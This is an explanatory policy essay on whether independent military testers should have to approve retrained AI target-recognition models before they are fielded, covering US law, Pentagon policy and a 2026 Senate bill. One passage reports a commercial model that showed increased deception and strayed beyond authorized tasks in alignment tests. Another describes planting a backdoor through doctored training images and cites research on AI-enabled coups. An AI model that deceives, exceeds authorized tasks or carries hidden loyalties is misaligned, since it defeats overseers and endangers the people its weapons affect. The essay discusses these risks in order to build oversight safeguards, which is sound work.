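# Should independent operational testers have to approve retrained military AI models before they are fielded?

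## What operational testers do and what a second approver would be

In operational testing, typical users try out a complete military system in realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. In the United States, organizations separate from the developers run these tests and report the results to the officials who decide whether to buy or field the system. This arrangement took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the systems tested were aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles, which change slowly once they leave the factory.

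Many weapons now contain AI models, and developers may retrain or replace a model every few weeks. Each new version can behave differently from the one the testers examined. Should independent testers have to approve it before anyone uses it in operations?

Suppose an Army brigade flies small armed drones. Their cameras feed a target-recognition model, which draws a box around each vehicle in the picture and labels it as a tank, missile launcher or truck. A soldier reads the labels and decides whether to strike. Version 7 of the model did well in operational testing on a desert range in summer. In November the brigade moves north, and the drone operators notice that the model misses launchers parked under snow-covered netting. The contractor gathers 6,000 images from the drones' flights, labels them and retrains the model. Two weeks later version 8 is ready, and on the contractor's test images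 it finds far more of the launchers. The brigade commander wants it immediately, but no soldier has flown with it yet, and someone has to decide whether to field it.

The decision to put a particular model version into operational use is a *model release*. Version 8 is a *retrained model*, meaning one whose learned parameters have changed since its last test. The term also covers a vendor's replacement model, whether or not the vendor explains how it differs.

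### Two kinds of testing

The contractor's check of version 8 is *developmental testing*, which a program's government staff and contractor usually do during development to learn whether a system meets its specifications. Its purpose is to give feedback on the design, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only the government conducts operational testing. The Department of Defense instruction that governs it, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls for trained operators, realistic threats and a system that represents the one the troops will get.

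For the drone, a developmental test might measure whether the model detects 90 percent of the launchers in a set of labeled photographs. An operational test would check whether a cold, tired soldier with a jammed radio link can use it to find launchers without mistaking logging trucks for them. Testers report their findings under two headings, *effectiveness* and *suitability*, which the Air Force's test agency explains in a history of its origins (AFOTEC 2022). Effectiveness is how well the system performed its mission. Suitability is whether users can keep it available, reliable and in repair where they will operate it.

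Operational testing traditionally follows developmental testing. In the Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. If it passes, the Air Force clears it for fielding.

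There are two reasons to keep operational testing separate from developmental testing. First, a system can meet its full specification and still be of little use in combat because the specification left something out. Second, the people who built a system, and whose schedule depends on the result, are poorly suited to grade it. In July 1970, a presidential panel on defense recommended that each service set up a test organization independent of both developer and user, reporting directly to the service's chief. Congress later required a similar separation by law at the top of the Pentagon. The text in PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces* bars the department's chief operational tester from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice.

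Operational tests find failures that developers missed or left unfixed. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, counts 167 systems whose effectiveness the office could assess for fiscal years 2016 to 2024. The office rated 89 of them as effective, and the rest fell short in whole or in part.

The division is less firm than it was. The same annual report argues for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separate stages of contractor, developmental and operational testing. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026), by the Army's test commander and a senior colleague, explains that the Army is already replacing this sequence with evaluation that runs throughout a program and draws on vendors' data and unit exercises. The National Academies concluded that a sharp line between developmental and operational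 testing worked well for aircraft but fails when the Air Force applies it to AI.

### Who takes part

The *program manager* runs the system's acquisition and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. The *contractor* builds the system and, in the drone case, also retrains the model. The official who decides on production or fielding ranks above the program manager, and the Pentagon calls this official the milestone decision authority. For some programs, it is the under secretary in charge of acquisition, who "considers" the operational test reports when making the decision, under the Department of Defense instruction.

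The Pentagon began reorganizing this layer in November 2025. New portfolio acquisition executives each oversee a family of programs, and in the Army their responsibilities range from requirements and contracting to testing and sustainment, according to *Capability Program Executive Simulation, Training, Test and Threat* (2026), from the military's media service, DVIDS. One official may therefore be responsible both for fielding a capability quickly and for much of the testing along the way.

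Four *service test agencies* conduct the operational tests.

- **Army:** the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) reports directly to the Chief of Staff of the Army, according to U.S. Army's *Army Command Structure*. It runs developmental as well as operational tests, so in the Army the separation between the two lies inside a single command.
- **Navy:** the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) answers to the Chief of Naval Operations, whom it advises on the effectiveness and suitability of new systems, as AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations* records. It tests with sailors from the fleet.
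- **Air Force:** the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) is a direct reporting unit to the Chief of Staff of the Air Force. In 2022 it had more than 670 staff, by the count in AFOTEC's *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center*, and its test teams include people from the commands that will use the equipment.
- **Marine Corps:** the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity (MCOTEA) tests all new equipment for the Corps. It has traditionally reported to the Assistant Commandant, the service's second-ranking officer.

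The reporting line for the Army's testers has become less clear. In November 2026 the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command described itself as working "in direct support of" the Army Transformation and Training Command, which develops the Army's future force. A unit in direct support normally stays under its own chain of command while answering another unit's requests for help. The testers could therefore still report to the Chief of Staff, but the arrangement ties their daily work to a command with an interest in fielding new equipment.

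Each of the four agencies is part of the service that will own the weapon. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) works outside that service. The abbreviation refers both to the official, here called the *Director*, and to the Director's staff, here called *the test office*. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation", according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. By law, the Director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for acquisition. Amy Henninger, a computing specialist who had earlier advised the test office on software and cybersecurity, has been Director since March 23, 2026.

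The test office mostly oversees tests that the service agencies carry out. It concentrates on an *oversight list* of programs whose operational test plans the Director reviews and approves. DOT&E counted 173 systems on the list on September 30, 2025. A program can be listed because it is expensive, because Congress or the department's leaders are interested in it, or because it provides a critical capability or a militarily significant change to a weapon. A cheap drone might meet none of these criteria, in which case the Army's own agency would be the most senior operational tester involved.

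### What retraining changes

A target-recognition model is a long series of calculations that use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs labeled images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each parameter affects the model's output for many kinds of image, so an adjustment that helps it recognize launchers under snowy netting can also change its output for a truck in a desert.

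Suppose someone runs both versions of the drone's model on the same 1,000 pictures. Version 7 labels 900 correctly and version 8 labels 930. Version 8 could have corrected 70 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. Each new mistake is a *regression*, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The brigade may not care if the regressions are scattered among blurry pictures of tanks. But if most of them are logging trucks under snow that version 8 labels "missile launcher", the new version may be more dangerous despite its better score.

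Developers cannot avoid retraining. The National Academies say models in use are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. Instead of recommending a freeze, their report describes a cycle in which an operator detects that a model's behavior has drifted, developers retrain it on the new observations, and someone evaluates the result under "both previous and newly-observed conditions". The contractor in the drone case has tested the retrained model under only one of those two sets of conditions.

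If the contractor's test images come from the same flights as the training images, some may be near copies taken a second apart, which would make version 8 look better than it is. An *independent test dataset*, which the developers never see and which shares no examples with the training data, guards against this.

A drone with a retrained model has the same airframe, camera and warhead as before, and the only visible difference may be the version number. With ordinary software, an engineer can list the lines of code that changed and concentrate the testing on whatever depends on them. When a contractor retrains a model, the code may stay the same while a file of numbers changes. Nobody can tell from reading that file which vehicles the drone now labels differently, so someone has to run the model to find out.

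Testers already struggle to test systems that match the ones fielded. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing behind 10 of 26 system evaluations inadequate or only partly adequate, and one cause it listed was that the tested systems did not represent the fielded ones. This happens even with equipment that changes slowly. A frequently retrained model creates a new difference between the tested and fielded versions with every release.

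### The second approver

In the drone case, the program manager could release version 8 without outside consent. A *second approver* is a person or body outside the developing organization that must also consent to a release. The program manager would still choose when to propose a version and could still withhold one. The second approver could block a release but not order one.

Candidates for the second approver include an operational test agency and the Director. People use words like "approval" and "oversight" loosely for several different powers, so it helps to consider those powers in order of strength.

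If the testers have a right *to be consulted*, the program manager must ask what they think of version 8 but may disregard the answer. This takes little time. How much the testers' opinion matters depends on how much the deciding official respects them, or fears the consequences of having overruled them if something goes wrong.

*To report to Congress.* The testers can put their opinion before people who control the program's money. Before a major program goes beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, the Director must report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and what it showed, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016). In written answers before confirmation, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, Henninger described full-rate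 production as contingent on that reporting. However, an unfavorable report meets the requirement as well as a favorable one. Timing is also a problem with retrained models. The Army's testers now aim to brief first results within seven days of an operational event and publish a full evaluation within 60, by Gaydon and Barrett's account, but by day 60 the brigade could be using version 10 of the model.

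If testers approve the test plan, they decide what counts as an adequate test. They could require soldiers to fly version 8 over snow, with logging trucks in the scene. The Director approves operational test plans for major programs and signed 87 of them in fiscal year 2025, refusing one. Approving the plan gives testers leverage over the quality of the evidence, but no say over the release if the trial goes badly.

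The power to stop the release is a *veto*. Version 8 stays off the drones until the testers agree. A veto is the only one of the four powers that makes the testers' judgment decisive.

A veto can usually be bypassed through a *waiver*, a formal decision to skip or postpone a requirement. The veto's strength depends heavily on who may grant waivers. If the program manager can waive the testers' consent whenever the brigade is in a hurry, the testers are effectively only advisers. Testers with a veto also need not examine every version from scratch. Under a *pre-approved change plan*, they and the developers agree in advance which model changes may go out without fresh approval, and on what evidence. Such a plan might let the contractor add winter images freely, provided that regressions on an independent test dataset stay below a set number, but require consent for any new category of target.

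People want a second approver for one or both of two reasons. One is to catch versions that do not work, such as the version 8 that finds the launchers but also flags the logging trucks. This kind of error is an honest mistake, and the approver is valuable for being skilled at finding it.

The other reason for a second approver is that whoever retrains the model can change what every armed drone in the force treats as a target, without altering anything a soldier could see. A second approver would prevent that person or office from making such a change alone. The retrained model might work exactly as its makers intended and pass every performance test, so the approver would need to know what the change was for and be independent enough to refuse it.

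## What testers can block under present US law and policy

No US statute lets an independent tester stop a model release. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can keep an operational test from starting, and for a major weapon this can hold up full-rate production. Once the weapon is in service, Pentagon policy calls for more testing when its model changes, but officials outside the test organizations decide whether to release the new version.

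### Why Congress created the test office

The law that established the office dates from September 24, 1983, according to the U.S. Code. The Senate had backed the idea 91 to 5. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, members of the Senate and House armed services committees cited the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun as weapons whose failures had exposed poor operational testing.

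American troops in Vietnam found that their M16s jammed in combat. The Army had switched the cartridges to a different gunpowder after the early trials, and the new powder left more residue in the rifle and raised its rate of fire. As with version 8 of the drone's model, the troops received something the testers had not tried.

The Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, did badly in tests in the early 1980s while the Army kept buying it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, nearly two years after Congress created the test office.

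Congress wanted an official who could report findings to the Secretary of Defense and Congress without going through the people buying the weapon, but it left the decision to buy with the Pentagon's leaders. Three sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, now set out most of what the Director can do.

### Section 139: access and advice

Section 139 allows the President to remove the Director at any time. The current text, as PolicyRisk reproduces it, sets no fixed term or grounds for dismissal and requires only that the President give both houses of Congress the reasons for the removal.

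The legislators' letter describes an office that reports directly to the Secretary and to Congress. The law's wording on reporting to the Secretary is weaker than it was before 1993, when Congress deleted a sentence that had the Director report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally". A year later, Congress gave the Director the right to present views to the Secretary and the deputy secretary without anyone else's approval. So the Director can always take a warning about a model to the Secretary, who is free to disregard it.

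The Director informs Congress mainly through an annual report, due by January 31, which must assess the year's waivers of testing requirements. If the report is classified, the Director must also supply an unclassified version. The service secretaries may comment on a draft, but they cannot delay the report by replying late. The report covers the fiscal year that ended the previous September, so a model the Army released in November might first appear in it about 14 months later. Congressional committees can ask for information sooner, and the Director must provide it.

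The Director may see any records and data in the department that the Director considers necessary, and may send observers to any operational test. The legal definition of operational testing covers a "key component" of a weapon as well as the whole weapon, which plausibly includes a target-recognition model. But the right of access applies to data "in the Department of Defense", so the Director may have no statutory right to see training images that the contractor keeps on its own servers.

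Even a safety problem does not give the Director the power to halt anything. When operational testing of a major program reveals one, the Director must make sure that the program manager learns of it in time to consider it.

Congress last amended section 139 in December 2025, after deep staff cuts at the test office. The amendment requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties. It also requires the Director to conduct operational testing in a way that supports the aims of the acquisition system, but it adds no power to stop a purchase or a release.

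### Section 4171: test plans and full-rate production

The Director's strongest power is over test plans. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program may not begin until the Director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. A Director who thinks a plan leaves out winter conditions or funds too few flights can refuse to sign it.

That refusal matters because a second rule in the same section bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational testing. Under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, low-rate production exists partly to supply realistic articles for those tests and partly to let the factory build up speed. If the Director withholds approval, the test cannot start, so the program cannot complete it and move to full production. This comes close to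 a veto, but it applies to the quality of the test, and the Director has to use it before seeing any results.

The Director has less power after the test. The law requires the program to complete the test but does not require the weapon to pass. The Director must then send the same report to the Secretary and to Congress, and the Secretary may attach comments but may not edit it. The Pentagon has to wait for this report before it decides on full production, but it can then go ahead even if the Director has judged the weapon ineffective.

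The department can also decide to use a weapon operationally before the full-production decision, in which case the Director must report "as soon as practicable after the decision". The statute therefore allows troops to use a weapon before the Director has reported on it, and gives the Director no way to prevent this.

Several smaller provisions in section 4171 protect the quality of the test:

- The contractor's employees may not take part in the operational test of a major weapon, except in so far as the Secretary plans for them to help operate, maintain or support it in combat. A company that retrains a model during a deployment might fit that exception.
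- A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. For the drone, this would keep the company from choosing the pictures on which testers grade its model.
- An assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the initial operational test.
- For a system that is not a major program, the service test agency decides how many articles the service must buy for testing. This is the only decision that the section gives to a service test agency.

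Major programs are broadly the most expensive ones, so most of section 4171 would normally not apply to a cheap drone. The ban on contractors helping to set the criteria and the rule on how many articles to buy would still apply. However, section 139 lets the Director designate other acquisition programs as major, and section 4171 uses that definition for its rules on plan approval and reporting. The Director could therefore bring the drone program under those rules, and its full-production decision would then have to wait for the Director's report. Designation alone would probably not trigger the separate rule on completing initial operational testing, which covers only programs that buy a major weapon system.

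Congress has not changed section 4171 since 2021. A copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, checked for updates on November 12, 2026, has the same wording.

### Section 4172: live-fire testing

In live-fire testing, testers shoot at a vehicle loaded with its normal fuel and explosives to learn how well it and its occupants survive, or fire a missile at realistic targets to learn how much damage it does. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4172, covered systems may not move beyond low-rate production until this testing is complete and Congress has received a report on it.

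Under the statute, the Director monitors and reviews live-fire testing. The Secretary of Defense submits the report and may waive the tests. To waive them, the Secretary certifies to Congress, normally early in the program, that live-fire testing would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", and explains how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. The President may suspend the whole section in wartime or during a mobilization.

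Section 4172 is the only one of the three with a specific rule for upgrades. If the Secretary finds that a modification is likely to significantly affect a system's survivability or a missile's lethality, the improved version needs its own live-fire test. A retrained model that steers a missile toward a different part of a ship could arguably qualify. But the rule only prevents the improved missile from going beyond low-rate production, so it doesn't stop technicians from loading the new model onto missiles already in storage.

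### Why these rules miss a retrained model

The statutory bars all apply to the start of a test or to a production decision. They suit a weapon that a factory builds slowly at first and then in quantity, because testers can use the pause between the two stages to find faults before the military buys hundreds of copies. A model has no slow early production stage, because once the contractor has trained a new version, it can copy the file to every drone in a brigade in an afternoon.

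By then, the drone may have passed its production decision years earlier. Sections 139, 4171 and 4172 do not reopen that decision when the model changes. The Director's opinion on a weapon applies only to the items "actually tested", so a favorable report on version 7 does not cover version 8. The Army can still legally field version 8 without asking for a new opinion.

The Pentagon could run a large upgrade as a major program of its own, and the production rules would then apply, but nobody would do this for two weeks of retraining. Many fast-moving projects also begin outside the Director's oversight. Of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

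### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

Defense Department policy goes further than the statutes. The Director's office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems on every acquisition route and requires operational testing to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and to continue after fielding.

The manual was still in force in July 2026. The Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name) listed it that month in *DoW Issuances* with its original date and no recorded change. Because the manual is policy rather than law, Pentagon leaders can waive, revise or cancel it without going to Congress.

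The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, as the contractor does with the drone's pictures. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or generative AI, such as chatbots. The Director's office planned to add both once it had mature methods for testing them. The manual's procedures therefore do not apply to a language model that drafts strike plans, but the department's general instruction on operational testing still covers the system that contains the model.

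**Datasets.** The manual distinguishes four kinds, shown here with examples from the drone case.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model; nobody may use it to judge operational performance | Developers, with access for testers | Most of the 6,000 new winter images |
| Validation | Checks how well the model is learning and helps developers tune its settings | Developers, with access for testers | A few hundred images from the same flights |
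| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers | Other images from those flights |
| Independent test | Shows how the model copes with unfamiliar cases | Testers only | Army images from other snowy areas, with logging trucks and damaged frames |

The contractor's good result for version 8 came, at best, from the third kind of data. Independent test data must represent real operations, include faulty inputs and cover conditions outside the training data. They should also grow more comprehensive over time. The program manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets.

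**Access to the model.** The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The manual also tells the program manager to make trained models and the relevant data rights available to the program's test team, which partly fills the gap in section 139. Testers work with the program manager on contract terms that would give them the trained parameters and enough detail to check the developer's results. If the Army signed the drone contract without those terms, the testers would have little to enforce. They could still run version 8 on their own pictures, but could not readily investigate why it had started flagging trucks.

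**Triggers for new tests.** The provision that matters most for retraining requires the program manager to write a plan for the system's life after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger further operational testing. For example, an Army program manager might require a new test whenever the contractor adds a type of target or whenever the drones move to a new climate. Version 8 would need a test under the second criterion but not the first.

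So the official whose schedule is delayed by extra tests writes the rule for when they happen. Testers have some influence over that rule, because the program's test strategy must describe how the program will watch for changes that may call for more testing. For programs on the oversight list, the Director reviews and approves that strategy and decides on exceptions to the manual. The Director could refuse to approve the drone's strategy until the program manager accepted a strict trigger for retesting. If the program manager later ignored the trigger, the Director could record the deviation in the annual report but could not recall the model.

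**Regression testing.** Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and which regression tests follow. Testers must automate those tests as far as they can. For the drone, a computer could run versions 7 and 8 on the same pictures overnight and list every truck that only version 8 calls a launcher. The plans must also allow for chance in training. The contractor can train twice on the same images and get two different models, so testing one does not replace testing the other.

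The manual adds a check on the complete weapon. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a small processor, and compression can change its answers. Testers must consider this effect, so they need to try version 8 in the form the drone will carry.

**Going back to an earlier version.** Testers must support ways of monitoring the fielded system and returning to a previous version or a safer mode when it performs badly. The brigade could then put version 7 back on its drones after the first false alarms. But the manual does not authorize testers to order this, and it does not require their consent before a new version is released, even when the change has triggered a test.

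### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires outside approval for some changed algorithms before fielding. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Before the military fields one, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.

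A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Whether retraining meets that test depends largely on how broad the earlier approval was. If the three officials had approved an autonomous drone for attacking tanks in the desert, a version retrained to attack launchers in snowy forests would have a new target and environment. If they had approved it for attacking "military vehicles" in any climate, the same retraining might need no new review.

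For weapons under the office's oversight, the Director approves the operational and live-fire test plans and judges whether the testing met the required standard. The Director also oversees the standards for testing any changes made after the initial operational test. The Director is not one of the three approvers, though they would probably want the Director's judgment.

The review also has wide exemptions. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and several kinds of human-supervised defensive system, such as a ship's guns firing at incoming missiles. The directive's testing rules still apply to these weapons. The services must conduct realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever the acquisition route, "including T&E of any changes to the system" after the initial operational test. Read literally, this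 covers every retrained model in a guided weapon. But the service that owns the weapon is responsible for the testing, and the directive does not require an outside tester to approve the result.

The rules described here date from 2023 and may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deadline was September 3. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. It is unclear whether the department has since finished a new text.

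### Who could stop version 8

The brigade in the snow from the earlier example uses cheap drones that belong to no major program, and a soldier decides on every strike. Version 8 finds more launchers but also mistakes logging trucks for them.

Section 4171 does not block version 8, because version 8 involves no production decision. Section 4172 does not block it either, because a small drone has no crew to protect and the new model does not change its warhead. The three senior officials do not have to approve it, because a soldier selects each target and the drone therefore counts as semi-autonomous.

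The Army still has to test the change under Directive 3000.09, and the manual applies because the model learned from labeled pictures. Suppose the program manager's criteria require a new operational test in a new climate. ATEC, the Army's test command, sends soldiers to fly version 8 over snow, tests it on pictures the contractor has never seen, and finds the problem with the trucks. ATEC reports this to the program manager and the Army's leaders, but it has no formal power to do more.

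Neither ATEC nor the Director can stop version 8 from being fielded if all the officials in charge want it. The program manager or the official who oversees the program can hold it back, and the Army's leadership or the Secretary of Defense can order them to. The brigade commander can refuse to use it, or go back to version 7 if the drones allow it, but this commander wanted the new version immediately. The Director can ask for the test data, add the program to the oversight list, warn the Secretary and inform Congress.

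If the Army instead let the drone strike without waiting for the soldier, the drone would be an autonomous weapon. Unless a defensive exemption applied, the Army would need the three officials' approval before fielding it. The Army would also need approval before formal development of that mode, with the under secretary for research and engineering deciding in place of the under secretary for acquisition. Any of these officials could refuse. Version 9, two weeks later, would need their approval only if retraining had taken the drone outside what they approved.

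## The case for a tester's veto over retrained models

Everyone who can release version 8 of the drone's model has a reason to release it soon, while the testers who might object can only advise against it. That imbalance is the first argument for giving testers a veto. The second argument is about who controls armed machines, and it would hold even if every developer were careful.

### Incentives and consent

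The program manager, the contractor and the brigade commander all have reasons to want a retrained model released quickly. A delay disrupts the program manager's schedule within days, the contractor earns money by delivering new versions and wants the next contract, and the commander has drones that miss missile launchers. Even if all three are honest, this pressure can lead them to release a flawed model. If soldiers using version 8 strike logging trucks, the harm comes later and falls mostly on people outside the program, and investigators may struggle to trace it to a particular model file.

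An honest manager could make the wrong decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that having version 8 three weeks early is worth 10 points to the Army, and that there is a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 points of damage. The expected damage is 20 points, so the Army should wait if a three-week test would find the flaw. But if the manager gets credit for the whole benefit and blame for only a quarter of the damage, the manager sees an expected damage of only 5 points, and releasing the model looks right.

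Testers don't have to meet the manager's schedule, so they can give the flaw closer to the weight it deserves. But their incentives can mislead them too. People will blame them for passing a bad model and give them little credit for the launchers a good one finds, so they may hold back versions the Army should have.

The Sergeant York gun and the many systems the Director's office has rated less than effective give some historical support to the worry about developers. But these are whole weapons, and no comparable count seems to exist for retrained models.

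Supporters of a veto also argue that a retrained model is in effect a new system. Suppose soldiers showed 300 logging trucks to version 7 in realistic conditions and it mistook none of them for a launcher. Statisticians would then say with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate on such trucks is below about 1 percent. That figure applies to version 8 only if both versions classify such trucks the same way.

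The military should treat a retrained model as untested until someone outside the program has evidence that the earlier version's test results still apply. This claim is easier to defend than calling every version a new system, because most retraining probably changes a model much less than a new design would.

If testers can only advise, they may be easily overruled on retrained models. Under present law, officials can disregard the Director's advice. They might hesitate to do so on a billion-dollar production decision, because the Secretary of Defense and Congress will notice. But with a new model every two weeks, a program manager could overrule the testers up to 26 times a year, and decisions that small are unlikely to come up at a committee hearing.

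If the testers only advise, version 8 goes out even when their advice is late. Requiring their approval would keep it off the drones until they agree, which gives the program manager a reason to provide the training data, the model's parameters and some soldiers' time. The requirement could also keep a good model from troops who need it.

This argument is most open to dispute where it concludes that testers must consent because officials can ignore their advice. Someone could accept everything before that step and still prefer a milder remedy, such as requiring any official who overrules the testers to sign an explanation for Congress.

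### When a developer stops its own release

Developers sometimes hold back a bad model voluntarily. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

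A company under heavy competitive pressure stopped a planned release because of its own tests. This counts against any claim that developers will release whatever they build. It also suggests that a developer can find some faults before an outside tester has a copy of the model.

But this was one decision by one company. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have relaxed the standard without asking anyone. The public hears when a company calls off a planned release, but may never hear when one goes ahead over an employee's objections. So nobody can tell from this case how often developers stop when they should.

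A drone contractor also has different incentives from OpenAI, which sells to a very large public and stands to lose customers if a model deceives them. The contractor's customer is the Army, and in the drone example the Army's own commander is pressing for the new version. The contractor might still hold it back, but the Astra case gives little reason to count on that.

### Control over armed systems

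Even a developer who judges a model's quality perfectly could misuse the power to retrain it. An unlawful order to soldiers passes through many people, some of whom may refuse to carry it out. A weapon that relies on a model has no such safeguard. The model's parameters determine what the weapon treats as a target, so anyone who can change them can redirect every weapon that uses the model.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of the many soldiers and officials it would need today. They worry that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to those leaders, that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models, and that someone could build secret loyalties into a system.

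Someone could use retraining to hide a backdoor in a model. For example, an engineer could add a few hundred doctored pictures to the training data for a new version so that the model never labels a vehicle with a certain painted mark as a target. The model would still do as well as before on ordinary test pictures.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments write rules against AI systems helping with coups, and that several independent groups try to make the systems break those rules, though they do not ask for a tester's veto. They also want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties. For armed forces, they recommend buying AI systems from more than one provider and making sure no single person directs enough of them to stage a coup.

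A veto would apply similar reasoning to model releases. The Army could build its drones to load a model only if the file has two digital signatures, one from the program office and one from the testers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. The program office could not load version 9 alone, and nobody could swap the file after the testers signed it.

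The veto would work best against a contractor's employee, a program office or a commander acting alone. It would offer much less protection against a President or a Secretary of Defense, because the service test agencies and the Director are part of the executive branch and the President can remove the Director. Testers could also miss a hidden loyalty if they never showed the model the painted mark. To have a good chance of finding it, they would need the training data and a record of who changed that data.

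The argument about incentives and the argument about control support different kinds of veto. To catch honest mistakes, testers can concentrate on risky changes, such as use in a new climate or against a new type of target, and let minor updates through. But exempting minor updates is dangerous if the aim is to prevent one organization from secretly redirecting weapons, because a saboteur would choose an update that nobody checks. Only the control argument gives a strong reason to require a second signature on every version, even if most checks are brief and largely automatic.

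### What the Coons-Reed bill would require

No published proposal appears to require a tester's consent for every retraining. The closest are bills that US senators introduced in June 2026. Two of them require a senior official's approval before fielding, but neither assigns that decision to a tester.

The more influential of the two is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. They introduced it after the Pentagon tried to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards, according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), a statement from Coons's office. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, so its sponsors are not trying to slow adoption in general.

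Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify each autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" twice. The first verification comes before prototyping or formal development and covers the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The second comes before fielding, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At that point the under secretary must confirm several things:

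- The system and its operators' training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.
- Safety and cybersecurity features are in place.
- Lawyers have updated their review.
- Someone is monitoring for changes in data, use or surroundings that could cause a failure.

The list does not include a favorable operational test, and the Director takes no part in the decision. The Pentagon's current directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before fielding, so the bill would write into law an approval that depends on fewer people. The bill might cover more systems than the directive does, however, because it does not define "artificial intelligence capability". The phrase could include the target-recognition model on a drone whose operator chooses every target.

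The bill would instead give the Director a broad duty to "ensure" that every system under its policy, "regardless of the acquisition pathway or test and evaluation oversight status", works as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The duty would extend to cheap drones that are not on the oversight list.

The bill is more naturally read as letting the Director insist on testing but not block fielding. The under secretary's verification does not depend on the Director's agreement, and the bill provides no consequence if the Director is dissatisfied. Congress could have required that agreement explicitly, as existing law does when it forbids an operational test of a major weapon to begin without the Director's written approval. A supporter of the veto could still argue that the Director's duty implies a power to stop a release, since nobody can ensure that a weapon works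 if others may field it when it doesn't.

The bill is looser than its sponsors' account of it, even on timing. The summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, describes rigorous and realistic testing by the Director "before fielding", but the bill's list of the Director's duties sets no such deadline.

Retraining alone would not trigger a new verification. Each verification lasts three years, long enough for a contractor who retrains every two weeks to produce 78 versions. It also covers any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system, another phrase the bill leaves undefined.

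The Army could reasonably argue that version 8 is such a variant, because the drone and its intended targets are the same. A skeptic could answer that the contractor built version 8 to behave differently over snow. A new working group would advise the services on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but the bill does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

The testing provisions address retraining more directly. After the initial operational test, any further change must undergo appropriate testing "as directed by the Director". The Director could therefore order a test of version 8, a power that goes beyond existing law. But the stated purpose of these tests is to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and lawyers could disagree about whether a tendency to mistake trucks for launchers counts as degrading a safety feature.

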